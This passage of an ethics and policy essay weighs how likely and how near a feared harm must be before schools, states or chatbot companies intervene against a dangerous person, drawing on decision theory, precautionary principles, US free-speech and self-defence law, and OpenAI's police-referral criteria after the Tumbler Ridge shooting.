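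This is a good reason to distrust any single acceptable probability reported by a survey, including the judges' 26%. It also makes a written threshold of, say, 20% less precise than it looks if staff estimate the probability by intuition. The same counsellor might put the 17-year-old above or below the threshold depending on the form used.

People's answers also depend on whether they are likely to bear the burden. Jellema describes a survey by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John about using physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed, while the median doctor thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under Kaplan's formula, the threshold is about 99% for the patients and 12.5% for the doctors. Averaging the two would produce a number that neither group accepts.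 Officials who set a threshold without asking anyone who has been subjected to the measure are likely to set it too low.

Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine themselves as both victim and prisoner, and used questions without percentages, such as how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and an aggravated assault with a month. The answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

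On these figures, a month's detention to prevent an aggravated assault prevents more harm than it causes only if the assault is almost certain. Actual predictions are far less certain. Stevenson and Mayson cite a widely used risk tool whose highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one offence.

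The same answers give limits for the two invented cases if the feared harm is an aggravated assault instead of a killing. The burden on each person could be at most as bad as about four minutes in jail in the first case, and a day and a half in the second. None of these surveys asked about measures aimed at beliefs, but Stevenson and Mayson's method would suit such measures well. Researchers could ask how many weeks of compulsory mentoring, or of secret persuasion discovered afterwards, would be as bad as a robbery.

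### Slobogin's sliding scale

The American legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, proposes a scale of thresholds drawn from existing law. Under this "risk-proportionality principle", the government must prove that the probability and magnitude of harm are proportionate to the length and nature of the intervention it plans. He had already argued in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* that the required level of danger should vary with the intervention.

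The scale starts with the police stop, for which American police need "reasonable suspicion". Federal judges in one survey put that at roughly 20% to 30% certainty, and case law allows the stop to last about 20 minutes. For incarceration, Slobogin suggests a threshold of perhaps 50%, rising the longer it lasts. Execution would require near certainty of a seriously violent felony, and even then Slobogin would almost always rule it out, because prison protects the public equally well.

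Slobogin also warns that officials can appear to meet a high threshold without doing so. In Texas, prosecutors seeking a death sentence had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" of future criminal violence. They could meet that standard by being very sure of a small risk, and Slobogin points out that the risk could be below 50% and the crime a simple assault. Similarly, a school that is "certain" the 17-year-old poses "some risk" may be confident only that the risk is small.

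On this scale, an offer to see a counsellor should require far less than a 20% risk, because it burdens a boy much less than a police stop. A compulsory course lasting months burdens him much more than a stop, so it should require considerably more than 20%, if anything can justify it. Under Slobogin's related rule that the state must use the least drastic effective means, the school should not order the course if offering a conversation would work as well.

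The break-even rule allows a police stop on weaker evidence than Slobogin does. If 20 minutes on the street is as bad as 20 minutes in jail, and the stop always prevents a burglary, Stevenson and Mayson's figures give a threshold of about 1.4%. There are good reasons to require stronger evidence by law. Police can stop the same person repeatedly, and officers who need almost no evidence can stop whoever they dislike. A calculation about a single stop leaves out both problems, so it is best to treat the break-even figure as a minimum, especially when officials choose whom to approach.

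Slobogin also requires that a person has committed a crime, or done something that poses an imminent risk of one, before the state can detain them preventively. Without this condition, people could lose their liberty because of their age, poverty or mental condition, which they can't easily change. The 17-year-old has done nothing of this kind, so Slobogin would not allow the state to detain him, however confident the prediction, but the condition would not stop a teacher from talking to him.

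### When the feared harm is enormous

Because severity is in the denominator of the break-even rule, a large enough harm can bring the threshold close to zero. Suppose a biology student reads about deadly viruses and says there are too many people in the world. From this alone, an official guesses that the student has a one in a million chance of releasing a virus that kills a million people, and that compulsory re-education would lower this chance by 10%. The expected benefit is a tenth of a life. At 40 years per life, the rule would allow a burden as bad as losing four years of life.

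In *Dennis*, the feared harm was the destruction of the government, so the justices in the majority felt little need to establish how likely it was.

One reply is to cap severity, so that no harm counts for more than, say, 1,000 deaths. This would cut the permitted burden on the student from four years to about a day and a half. But the cap treats a million deaths as no worse than a thousand, which is hard to believe. It would also lead officials to neglect cheap and harmless precautions against the worst disasters.

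Another reply is to ignore probabilities below a minimum. With a minimum of one in a thousand, officials could do nothing to the student. They also could not offer a conversation to anyone in the first invented case, where the risk is 0.09%, even though the conversation would do more good than harm. A million people just below the minimum would cause almost 1,000 harms. A minimum makes more sense if it applies only to coercive measures, and requiring evidence of something the person has done, as Slobogin does, is better than relying on a number that an official may have guessed.

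A further reply is to count the burden on everyone affected, including harms that the calculation for one student leaves out. Other students may avoid virology or keep quiet about their opinions, and a community that feels under suspicion may stop reporting real threats. Repeating the calculation for more people like the student would not support this reply, because the expected benefit would grow as fast as the burden.

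It also provides a check on the probability. If 10 million people have read similar books and made similar remarks, a one in a million chance for each implies ten such catastrophes. Suppose the real chance of even one is 1 in 1,000 over the same period. Each person then has, on average, a one in 10 billion chance of causing it, and the permitted burden falls from four years to about three and a half hours. Most alarming calculations of this kind probably contain a similar error, because "one in a million" sounds cautious if nobody has checked how many other people fit the description.

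The check can't remove the problem altogether. If the evidence really showed a one in a million chance for this student, the rule would still allow the four-year burden. A cap on the burden is a better safeguard here than a cap on severity. It would let a laboratory interview everyone who wants to handle dangerous viruses, and refuse access to anyone who worries the interviewers, without letting the state force a student through re-education because of a remark.

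## Deciding when the probability is unknown

The break-even rule needs a probability, and the official who gave the biology student a one in a million chance of releasing a virus was only guessing. Decision theorists speak of risk when someone can put a probability on each possible outcome, and of uncertainty when people know what might happen but not how likely it is. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. John Maynard Keynes considered the price of copper in 20 years uncertain in this sense, but not a game of roulette. People can still name a number under uncertainty. The philosopher Jon Elster noted that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

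In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a middle case, bounded uncertainty, in which people know that a probability lies within some range but nothing more. The risk from a single unusual person is usually of this kind. The 17-year-old belongs to several groups, such as boys of his age, people who admire mass killers, and people who confide in a teacher. Each group has its own base rate, but nobody has measured the rate for people who belong to all three. A new kind of threat is closer to pure uncertainty. If some users start discussing murder with a chatbot every night for months, there may be no earlier group whose record could set even rough limits on the probability.

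Upper and lower limits on a probability can settle some decisions. Suppose the boy's chance of killing one person in the next ten years lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and a measure would lower it by 10%. If a killing takes away 40 years of life, the largest permissible burden is about 21 minutes at the bottom of that range and about 15 days at the top. A 20-minute talk is therefore justified throughout the range, and a compulsory course that is as bad for him as losing a month is too burdensome even at the top. The decision depends on the missing probability only when a measure's burden falls between those two amounts. An hour with a counsellor, for example, is worthwhile if his chance is above about 1 in 35,000.

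If the official fills the gap by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, the result depends on how he or she lists them. If the two possibilities are that the boy kills or doesn't, the chance that he kills is 50%. If the official lists shooting, stabbing and neither, it rises to two in three. Sunstein calls this approach essentially arbitrary, since having no evidence about the probabilities is no reason to think them equal.

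### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental regulators have argued about this problem for decades, usually under the name of the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This weak form of the principle rules out one reason for inaction but doesn't specify what governments should do.

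About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They said that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even without full scientific proof of cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. The strong form of the principle requires action unless someone shows that the activity is safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics often take this to require absolute proof of safety, but supporters generally mean proof to a set standard.

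Some philosophers extend the harm principle to include precaution, so that the state may restrict liberty to prevent a severe and scientifically plausible harm even when its probability is unknown. This would fill the gap Mill left, but precaution was designed for things like chemicals. A manufacturer can test a chemical before selling it, and loses money if a regulator wrongly keeps it off the market. The 17-year-old can't run a test to show that he will never kill anyone, and he loses far more than money if a school wrongly treats him as a killer.

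### From pollution to terrorism

The Bush administration rejected precautionary arguments about climate change but used very similar ones about terrorism. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, it promised to act against threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) compares this with the precautionary principle in environmental policy and finds the same reasoning, including the reversed burden of proof. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British leaders insisted that Saddam Hussein had to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction.

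He had no good way to do so. Stern and Wiener observe that handing over some weapons would have raised suspicions that he was hiding more, while a denial would have looked like stonewalling. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, complained that the Bush administration treated "unaccounted for" as equal to "existing". American investigators later concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its capacity to make such weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War. The Xinjiang command made much the same mistake as the Bush administration when it treated people who were hard to check as an extra risk.

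The journalist Ron Suskind reported a blunter rule in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). Vice President Dick Cheney held that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This rule starts with a probability and then ignores it, so it isn't really a rule for uncertainty. It is also unnecessary, because the break-even rule already gives great weight to a small chance of an enormous harm. Rounding 1% up to 100% multiplies the permissible burden by 100. For a teenager with a 1% chance of killing one person, and a measure that lowers that chance by a tenth, the limit would rise from 15 days to four years.

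Lucia Zedner, writing about pre-crime, describes a similar change in criminal justice. Once officials aim to forestall offences that may never happen, a lack of evidence no longer holds them back and may even seem like a reason to act sooner. *The subjugated knowledge of Prevent* (Pettinger, 2020) argues that the Prevent programme works this way, by looking for danger in individuals before it has taken any visible form. Pettinger interviewed 17 people who worked on Prevent and about 30 former combatants from Northern Ireland, where the programme doesn't operate. The combatants firmly denied that they had been vulnerable and radicalised by others, and said they had chosen to fight. They have an obvious motive to remember it that way, so their accounts don't prove that counselling would have failed. But the accounts do suggest that officials may be wrong about why people turn to violence, as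 well as about who will.

Precaution can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Stern and Wiener report that Israel stopped demolishing the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives after its own analysts found that the policy inspired more terrorism. They think an uncertain threat may still justify early action if the expected benefits exceed the costs and side effects, but that even a real threat doesn't justify a measure that makes matters worse.

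### Sunstein's objection

In an earlier article, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts weak precaution as sensible but argues that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that delays a new drug for long safety tests protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without a treatment that might have saved them. Under a rule to avoid any possible serious harm, the government may neither approve the drug nor delay it.

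Sunstein's examples concern health and the environment, but the argument applies equally to beliefs. If nobody tries to influence the boy, he may kill someone. If the authorities force him to change his views, they may humiliate a harmless teenager or turn him into an attacker. If they do this to everyone with alarming opinions, they may come to decide what people are allowed to think. Nobody can give a probability for that, but it is realistic, because it has happened in Xinjiang. An official who must prevent every realistic catastrophe would therefore have to both influence the boy and leave him alone.

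People can miss this conflict because some dangers are much easier to picture than others. Sunstein notes that during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions, including extra driving, that probably increased their overall risk. Similarly, a school shooting is easier to picture than a thousand pupils who stop telling teachers what they think.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein has chosen an implausibly strict version. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a good reply for asbestos, where decades of delay killed people. For beliefs, the reply is stronger when the measure is a conversation over lunch than when it is compulsory re-education, which threatens freedom of thought.

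### Whether Gardiner's conditions break the tie

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He imagines a choice between A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

Maximin is generally far too cautious, since it would reject a huge gain to avoid a slightly worse loss. Gardiner (2004) therefore limits it to cases that meet conditions taken from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities and care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. In a 2006 essay, he added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. He thinks climate change reasonably fits these conditions, partly because economists put the cost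 of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production. Sunstein doubts that anyone should care so little about higher energy prices and the poverty they could cause. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though he finds it attractive under a few conditions.

For the 17-year-old, some of these conditions hold better than others. Nobody can estimate the probability reliably, although it has limits, and a massacre is an unacceptable outcome that could realistically happen. Whether people care little about what they give up depends on the intervention. A conversation he can decline takes about an hour. A compulsory course takes away some of his freedom to decide what he values, which most people care about a great deal. It could also lead to officials enforcing opinions, which is also unacceptable, so it may not be the safe option.

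Maximin favours a precaution that rules out the worst outcome. Persuasion can't do that, so maximin would not favour the course even if nobody minded it. Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail, and it would harm the animals that drink there in any case. The worst outcome is a dead lake and harmed animals, so maximin recommends adding nothing.

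Let *H* again be the severity of the killing and *C* the burden of the measure. The possible results are:

| | The measure stops a killing | He was never going to kill | He kills despite the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the measure | −*C* | −*C* | −(*H* + *C*) |
| Do nothing | −*H* | 0 | −*H* |

The worst result of using the measure is *H* + *C*, and the worst result of doing nothing is *H*. Doing nothing is therefore the maximin choice, even if the measure is as mild as arguing with the person who holds the belief.

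A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best possible result in the same circumstances. Someone who uses the measure can regret at most *C*, by burdening the boy for no benefit. Someone who does nothing can regret at most *H* − *C*, by failing to prevent a killing. The rule therefore favours the measure whenever *C* is less than half of *H*. If a killing takes away 40 years of life, the rule would allow a burden of almost 20 years just because the measure might work.

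Neither result is believable, and both come from ignoring probability completely. Gardiner's conditions do not justify using maximin here. They suit precautions that nearly guarantee an acceptable result, such as locking up the only gun the boy could get, much better than attempts to change his mind. Offering him a conversation is still a good idea, but because its downsides are so small, not because maximin favours it. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and rejects Gardiner's hope of capturing precaution in a single rule.

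### What each version supports for the teenager

The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses Sunstein's objection more directly by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the same version of the precautionary principle must not recommend both for and against a measure. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the measures that pass the consistency test. Suppose a school's rule is to prevent anything that could conceivably lead to a killing. The rule is inconsistent because it would recommend the compulsory course, since the boy might kill without it, and also forbid the course, since it might turn him or another pupil into a killer. The school could fix the rule by requiring credible evidence that a danger exists and that the remedy would reduce it, but no such evidence supports the course.

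Strong precaution gives opposite answers depending on who has to prove safety, as the last two columns of this table show.

| Measure | Weak precaution | Strong, if the boy must prove he is safe | Strong, if the school or company must prove the measure is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson for the whole year group | Supports it | Not enough | Probably allows it |
| Offered conversation or counsellor | Supports it | Not enough | Allows it if refusing has no penalty |
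| Secret persuasion by a chatbot | Gives no reason for secrecy | Could allow it | Forbids it |
| Compulsory course to change his views | No support, as nobody has shown that it works | Could require it | Forbids it |

Weak precaution gives the most sensible answers. The teacher shouldn't wait for proof that the boy is dangerous before asking how he is, and the word "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration excludes expensive measures that nobody has reason to think would work.

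Making the boy prove that he is safe would be unfair, and the school might have to make him reveal his thoughts, which the UN Human Rights Committee says nobody may be compelled to do. The burden belongs more naturally with the people who propose to influence him. The Wingspread statement put it on the proponent of an activity, and here the activity is changing someone's values. A company that wants its chatbot to do this can run trials, publish the results and drop the plan if they are bad, whereas the boy has no comparable way to show that he is safe. But the burden should vary with the measure, because a teacher should not need a clinical trial before talking to him.

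### What uncertainty can justify

A measure that produces information is especially useful under uncertainty. The economist Alan Randall argues that a remedy should both protect people and generate evidence about the threat. The more evidence it is likely to generate, the less evidence should be needed before using it. Steel also counts further study as a possible precaution. A voluntary meeting with a counsellor can both protect people and generate evidence. If the counsellor learns that the boy has no way to get a weapon and was repeating a joke, the top of his range might fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. On the earlier assumptions, the largest permissible burden would then fall from 15 days to about three and a half hours. If she learns that he has bought a rifle, the whole range moves up, and dealing with the rifle becomes more urgent than addressing his opinions.

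Gathering information about a person also burdens him. Reading all his messages would invade his privacy much more than asking him a question, and a counsellor who secretly reports to the police is no longer simply offering help. The counsellor should tell him at the start what she would have to pass on.

People can die while others wait for better information, so uncertainty isn't always a reason to delay. Stern and Wiener recommend an independent review before governments take precautionary action against terrorism. They would make it more thorough when a mistake would do more damage, and quicker when the decision is urgent. A school could apply the same idea by letting a teacher talk to the boy today and requiring someone outside the school to approve anything compulsory. It could also set a date to end the counselling and delete its notes, unless new evidence gives a reason to continue.

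Lasting change is much harder to justify. The boy gets most of his privacy back if the school closes his file, but if someone has secretly reshaped his values, he may never know what he lost. The Rio Declaration singles out irreversible damage for special caution, and that caution should also cover damage that officials might do to a harmless person's mind.

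## How near in time the harm must be

The break-even rule has no term for time. If the 17-year-old has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, the rule permits the same burden whether the killing would happen this Friday or next spring. Yet many laws about dangerous people and dangerous speech depend on how soon the harm would happen, as did OpenAI's rule for calling the police.

Nearness can matter through the rule's existing terms, because it affects how good the probability estimate is, how well a measure works, and which milder measures are still available. It may also matter in its own right. American judges have argued about nearness since the First World War, mostly in cases about political speech.

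### From clear and present danger to imminent lawless action

In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official who had helped send anti-conscription leaflets to drafted men. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state could punish words that created a "clear and present danger" of a harm it had a right to prevent. He called this "a question of proximity and degree" and conceded that the same leaflets would have been lawful in peacetime. The test was less strict than it sounds, since the leaflet proposed nothing more violent than a petition and the government did not have to show that it had persuaded anyone to refuse to serve.

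Justice Louis Brandeis explained in *Whitney v. California* (1927) why a danger should have to be present, which Holmes had not done. A California jury had convicted Anita Whitney for helping to found a branch of the Communist Labor Party, although she had argued at its convention for winning power through elections. Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose bad ideas through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". In his view, the state may use force only in an emergency, when the harm could happen before anyone has a chance to answer the speaker.

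Brandeis also required the harm to be serious and reasonably likely. He thought a state could not make it a felony to join a society that taught walkers they had a moral right to cross other people's waste land, even if trespassing was about to follow. He still voted to uphold Whitney's conviction, partly because she had not raised this defence at her trial, and his account of nearness was not yet law.

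The Court moved away from requiring imminent harm in *Dennis*, where the gravity of a revolution made up for its distance, and returned to the requirement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to film a rally at which he said that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government went on suppressing white people. The Court reversed his conviction and overruled *Whitney*. A state may now punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court applied the rule to a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later," or possibly "again." It held that this was at worst a call for lawbreaking at some indefinite time, which the state could not punish.

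All these tests limit the state's power to punish or silence a speaker, but they don't limit argument, which Brandeis wanted people to use while there was time. As the harm gets nearer, the case for force gets stronger and there is less time for persuasion. If the boy might attack someone next year, a teacher has months to talk to him, and the police have little excuse for force. If he is walking towards the school with a rifle, persuasion is probably too slow and force is justified.

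Brandeis made two assumptions that may not hold for the boy. He assumed that discussion works, but in the experiments with chatbots, arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs without reducing support for violence. He also assumed that somebody hears the dangerous idea and can answer it, as at a rally, but a teenager who types to a chatbot at night may get no reply except the chatbot's.

### Whether imminence matters in itself

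Judges also use the word "imminent" in the law of self-defence. A person may generally use deadly force only against an imminent attack, and only if the force is necessary to stop it. The two conditions usually go together, because someone who expects an attack in a week can call the police. The legal scholar Paul Robinson invented a case in which force is necessary before the attack is imminent. A kidnapper announces that he will kill his captive in a week, and brings the captive food every morning. The captive can escape only by killing the kidnapper during one of these visits. The murder is not imminent on the first morning, but the captive gains nothing by waiting and may lose his chance.

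The real case of Judy Norman was much harder. She shot her husband while he slept, after he had beaten her for years and threatened to kill her. In 1989, the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that she could not claim self-defence because she had faced no imminent threat. In *On Self-Defense, Imminence, and Women Who Kill Their Batterers* (1993), Richard Rosen argued that imminence matters only as a sign of necessity, and that necessity should prevail when the two conflict. Kimberly Ferzan disagreed in *Defending Imminence* (2004), arguing that an imminent attack shows that the other person has become an aggressor. Without such an attack, she argued, the defender acts on a prediction about what someone will choose to do. Robinson's example is consistent with her view, because the kidnapper is already attacking his captive by holding him prisoner.

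On Rosen's view, the time that matters is the last moment when a measure would still work, which can be long before the harm. Taking a rifle away from a boy works until he leaves the house with it. Persuasion may take weeks, so it has to start much earlier, and someone who had to wait until an attack was imminent could never use it. This is a good reason to let a counsellor offer to talk before an attack is imminent.

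Officials could carelessly use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything, such as by claiming that beliefs harden at 18 and that a compulsory course at 17 is the last chance to prevent a massacre. But necessity also requires that no milder measure would prevent the harm later. If a boy has no weapon, his parents could lock up the family's guns, or the police could stop him once he began to prepare. Compulsory re-education would therefore almost never pass this test, even if no absolute right forbade it.

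Ferzan's argument considers whether someone has started to do wrong, which necessity leaves out, and treats imminence as evidence of it. Suppose one boy has bought a rifle and chosen the last day of term, five months away, for an attack, while another is furious tonight but has made no plan. Only the first boy has committed himself to an attack, even though it is more distant. Buying the rifle provides much of the evidence Ferzan wants, months before the attack would happen.

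Rosen is probably right that nearness has little moral weight of its own. Two equally certain killings are equally bad, whether they happen in a week or a year, if the same measures could prevent both. But imminence is still a useful legal requirement for using force, because officials can misjudge necessity and may want to believe that they must act. An onlooker can check whether a man is loading a gun more easily than whether this is the last chance to change his mind.

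### Acting now or waiting

Early action can be gentler. A counsellor with six months can meet a boy who might attack someone once a fortnight and let him cancel, whereas police with an hour may have to break down his door. But early forecasts are less accurate, because the boy has not yet made the choices that would lead to an attack. Over time, most harmless people give observers more reasons to stop worrying, while someone preparing an attack may buy a weapon or start following a victim.

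In an invented example, officials know that exactly one of 100 people will try to kill someone. If they act now, they must impose a preventive measure on all 100. If they wait a month, they can narrow the group to 10 that still includes the attacker, but there is a 30% chance that the attack happens first. The measure lowers the risk of the killing by 10% whether they use it now or in a month, and a killing again takes away 40 years of life.

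Acting now saves an average of four years of life, or 1,461 days, but burdens 100 people. Waiting gives a 70% chance of the same benefit while burdening only 10 people, and a 30% chance of no benefit and no burden. The table shows the benefit minus the total burden, in days of life, for increasingly harsh measures.

| Burden on each person | Act now | Wait a month | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
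| An hour | +1,457 | +1,022 | Act now |
| 10 days | +461 | +953 | Wait |
| 30 days | −1,539 | +813 | Wait |
| 180 days | −16,539 | −237 | Do neither |

Officials should act at once if the burden is less than about 4.7 days, and wait if it is more. If it is more than about 146 days, they should not act at all, because even 10 people would then lose more than the measure saves.

Waiting increases the chance of a killing by three percentage points, because there is a 30% chance that the attack comes first and the measure would have stopped only one attack in ten. People who demand early action usually assume that the measure would work. If it always did, waiting would increase the chance by 30 points, and acting now would be better up to a burden of about 47 days.

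Officials would seldom know the 30% figure, but they often don't need it. For an hour's conversation, acting now is better if the chance that the attack comes first is above about 1 in 390. For a measure that imposes a burden of 10 days, that chance would have to exceed 66%. Someone who has no idea when an attack might come can therefore still offer the conversation today and wait on the harsher measure.

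Delay may also make persuasion less effective. If the measure's effect halves during the month, to 5%, acting now becomes the better choice for burdens of up to about 10 days. Narrowing the group from 100 to 10 also requires somebody to watch these people or question those who know them. If that burdens each of the 100 as much as losing a day of life, waiting is better only when the measure's own burden exceeds 5.8 days, up from 4.7.

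Officials could also combine the options that the table presents as alternatives. They could offer everyone a conversation now and reserve anything harsher for the 10 people who still look dangerous in a month. A sensible school would do something similar with the 17-year-old, as long as it didn't count him among the 10 just for refusing the conversation.

A chatbot company must also choose whether to act on a worrying conversation now or wait. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that one message can seem harmless even when a pattern across several conversations suggests danger. Waiting lets the company's systems detect more of the pattern. OpenAI wrote in a later post that recognising risks that emerge only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

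### Eight months in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge user but did not report her to the police. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause people and their families. A company that ignored privacy and this distress would report far too many people.

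After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. O'Leary told the Canadian government that the company found the account only after the police had released her name, and then passed it to the police.

*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that she killed her mother and brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. At least 25 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack, and its leaders later apologised publicly for not doing so earlier.

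Local police had warning signs too. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. She had also made a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. Neither the police nor OpenAI had all of this information. If OpenAI had reported her in June, officers who already knew the household would have learned that she had spent several days describing gun violence to a chatbot. They might then have checked again for guns, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the killings.

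There may also have been evidence that OpenAI could not see. On 14 October 2026, American authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack, according to Al Jazeera's *The chatbot murder guide*. If the charge is true, she discussed the plan with someone else, and a company that looked for planning only in her chats could have missed it.

OpenAI's leaders were right in June that no attack was imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, since it was about eight months away. The case therefore counts more against the imminence test than against how they applied it. Requiring imminence makes sense before police break down a door, but much less sense before a company gives them information, because officers can respond slowly and gently, and eight months would have given them time to do so.

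But if a company reports users without requiring the harm to be near, a harmless user can also suffer, because the company doesn't control what the police do with the report. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved a child's life, but if the lawyer is right, it led to the detention of an innocent man.

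### What OpenAI changed in its criteria

OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" but changed what it requires. The table compares the company's old criteria with those in its letter of 26 February and its statement of 28 April.

| | June 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 28 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company tells the police | "Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
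| Evidence from the chats | Staff looked for "credible and imminent planning" | The user need not have stated a target, means and timing | The same |
| Help with difficult cases | About a dozen employees debated this one | Mental health and behavioural experts | The same |
| The account banned in June 2025 | Not reported | The company would report it | Not mentioned |

The April wording no longer specifies serious physical harm. OpenAI may now report less severe threats, or it may have shortened the sentence without changing its practice.

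OpenAI has loosened its requirement that violence be near by more than it first appears. O'Leary wrote that there may be a "potential risk of imminent violence" even if a user has not mentioned any timing. Staff used to need evidence that violence was near, but now it seems to be enough that it might be, which is true of many angry people. O'Leary also said the company would now report the June 2025 account, although the attack was then eight months away. Either reviewers would now see signs that wrongly suggested the attack was near, or "imminent" now means something closer to "serious". OpenAI should say which, because users can't tell from the word "imminent" when the company will report them.

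OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months" before the February letter, so that work began before the killings. It had already banned the account under the stricter criteria. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting should recheck accounts it recently banned for violence, since some of those users will now be above it. In her letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use, but not that it would recheck old cases.

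### Steps between a ban and a police report

The threshold that OpenAI applied in June 2025 governed reports to the police, not attempts to influence the user. OpenAI needed no evidence of imminent violence to have ChatGPT argue with her or suggest that she talk to someone, and it could not have used a rule about calling the police to decide whether to do so.

Banning someone's account is a poor substitute for trying to influence them. A ban takes away a tool they might use to plan violence, but it also ends the conversation and prevents the company from seeing whether the danger is growing. These losses are especially serious when the harm is distant, because there is still time to keep talking, which was Brandeis's remedy.

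OpenAI listed several gentler steps in its April statement. ChatGPT can point users to local crisis services and encourage them to contact a mental health professional or someone they trust. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, the company can alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, without showing them the conversations. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, so they were not available that June, and they work only for families who set them up.

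More steps followed on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, and is working on telling parents when it pauses a teenager's account. Since July, it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

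None of these steps requires the harm to be near. The 17-year-old could easily meet the condition for ending a chat, since admiring mass killers may well look like fixating on violence. The interruption would burden him much less than a police visit, but it might end the only conversation in which anything was challenging his views. A pause would be better if ChatGPT first told him why it was stopping and how to reach a person. But continuing would do harm if ChatGPT was encouraging him, so whether to keep him talking depends on what it is saying to him.

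OpenAI has not shown which of these steps work. It made more than 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that it gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many reports led to arrests or charges. The company promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To help set thresholds, these safety reports would have to include how many chats ChatGPT ended, how many of those users accepted help, and how long before any violence each warning came. OpenAI has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

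### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada may soon require one of the gentler steps by law. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June. Section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could cause death or serious bodily harm to someone. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human. The duty would apply to chatbots with many users, and to smaller ones that the government designates as a significant risk.

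Section 51 sets a high threshold for how severe the harm must be but none for how soon it must be expected. The word "immediately" applies to the interruption, so someone who intends to kill next year would get the same response as someone who intends to kill tonight. The section also has no test of probability beyond the stated intention.

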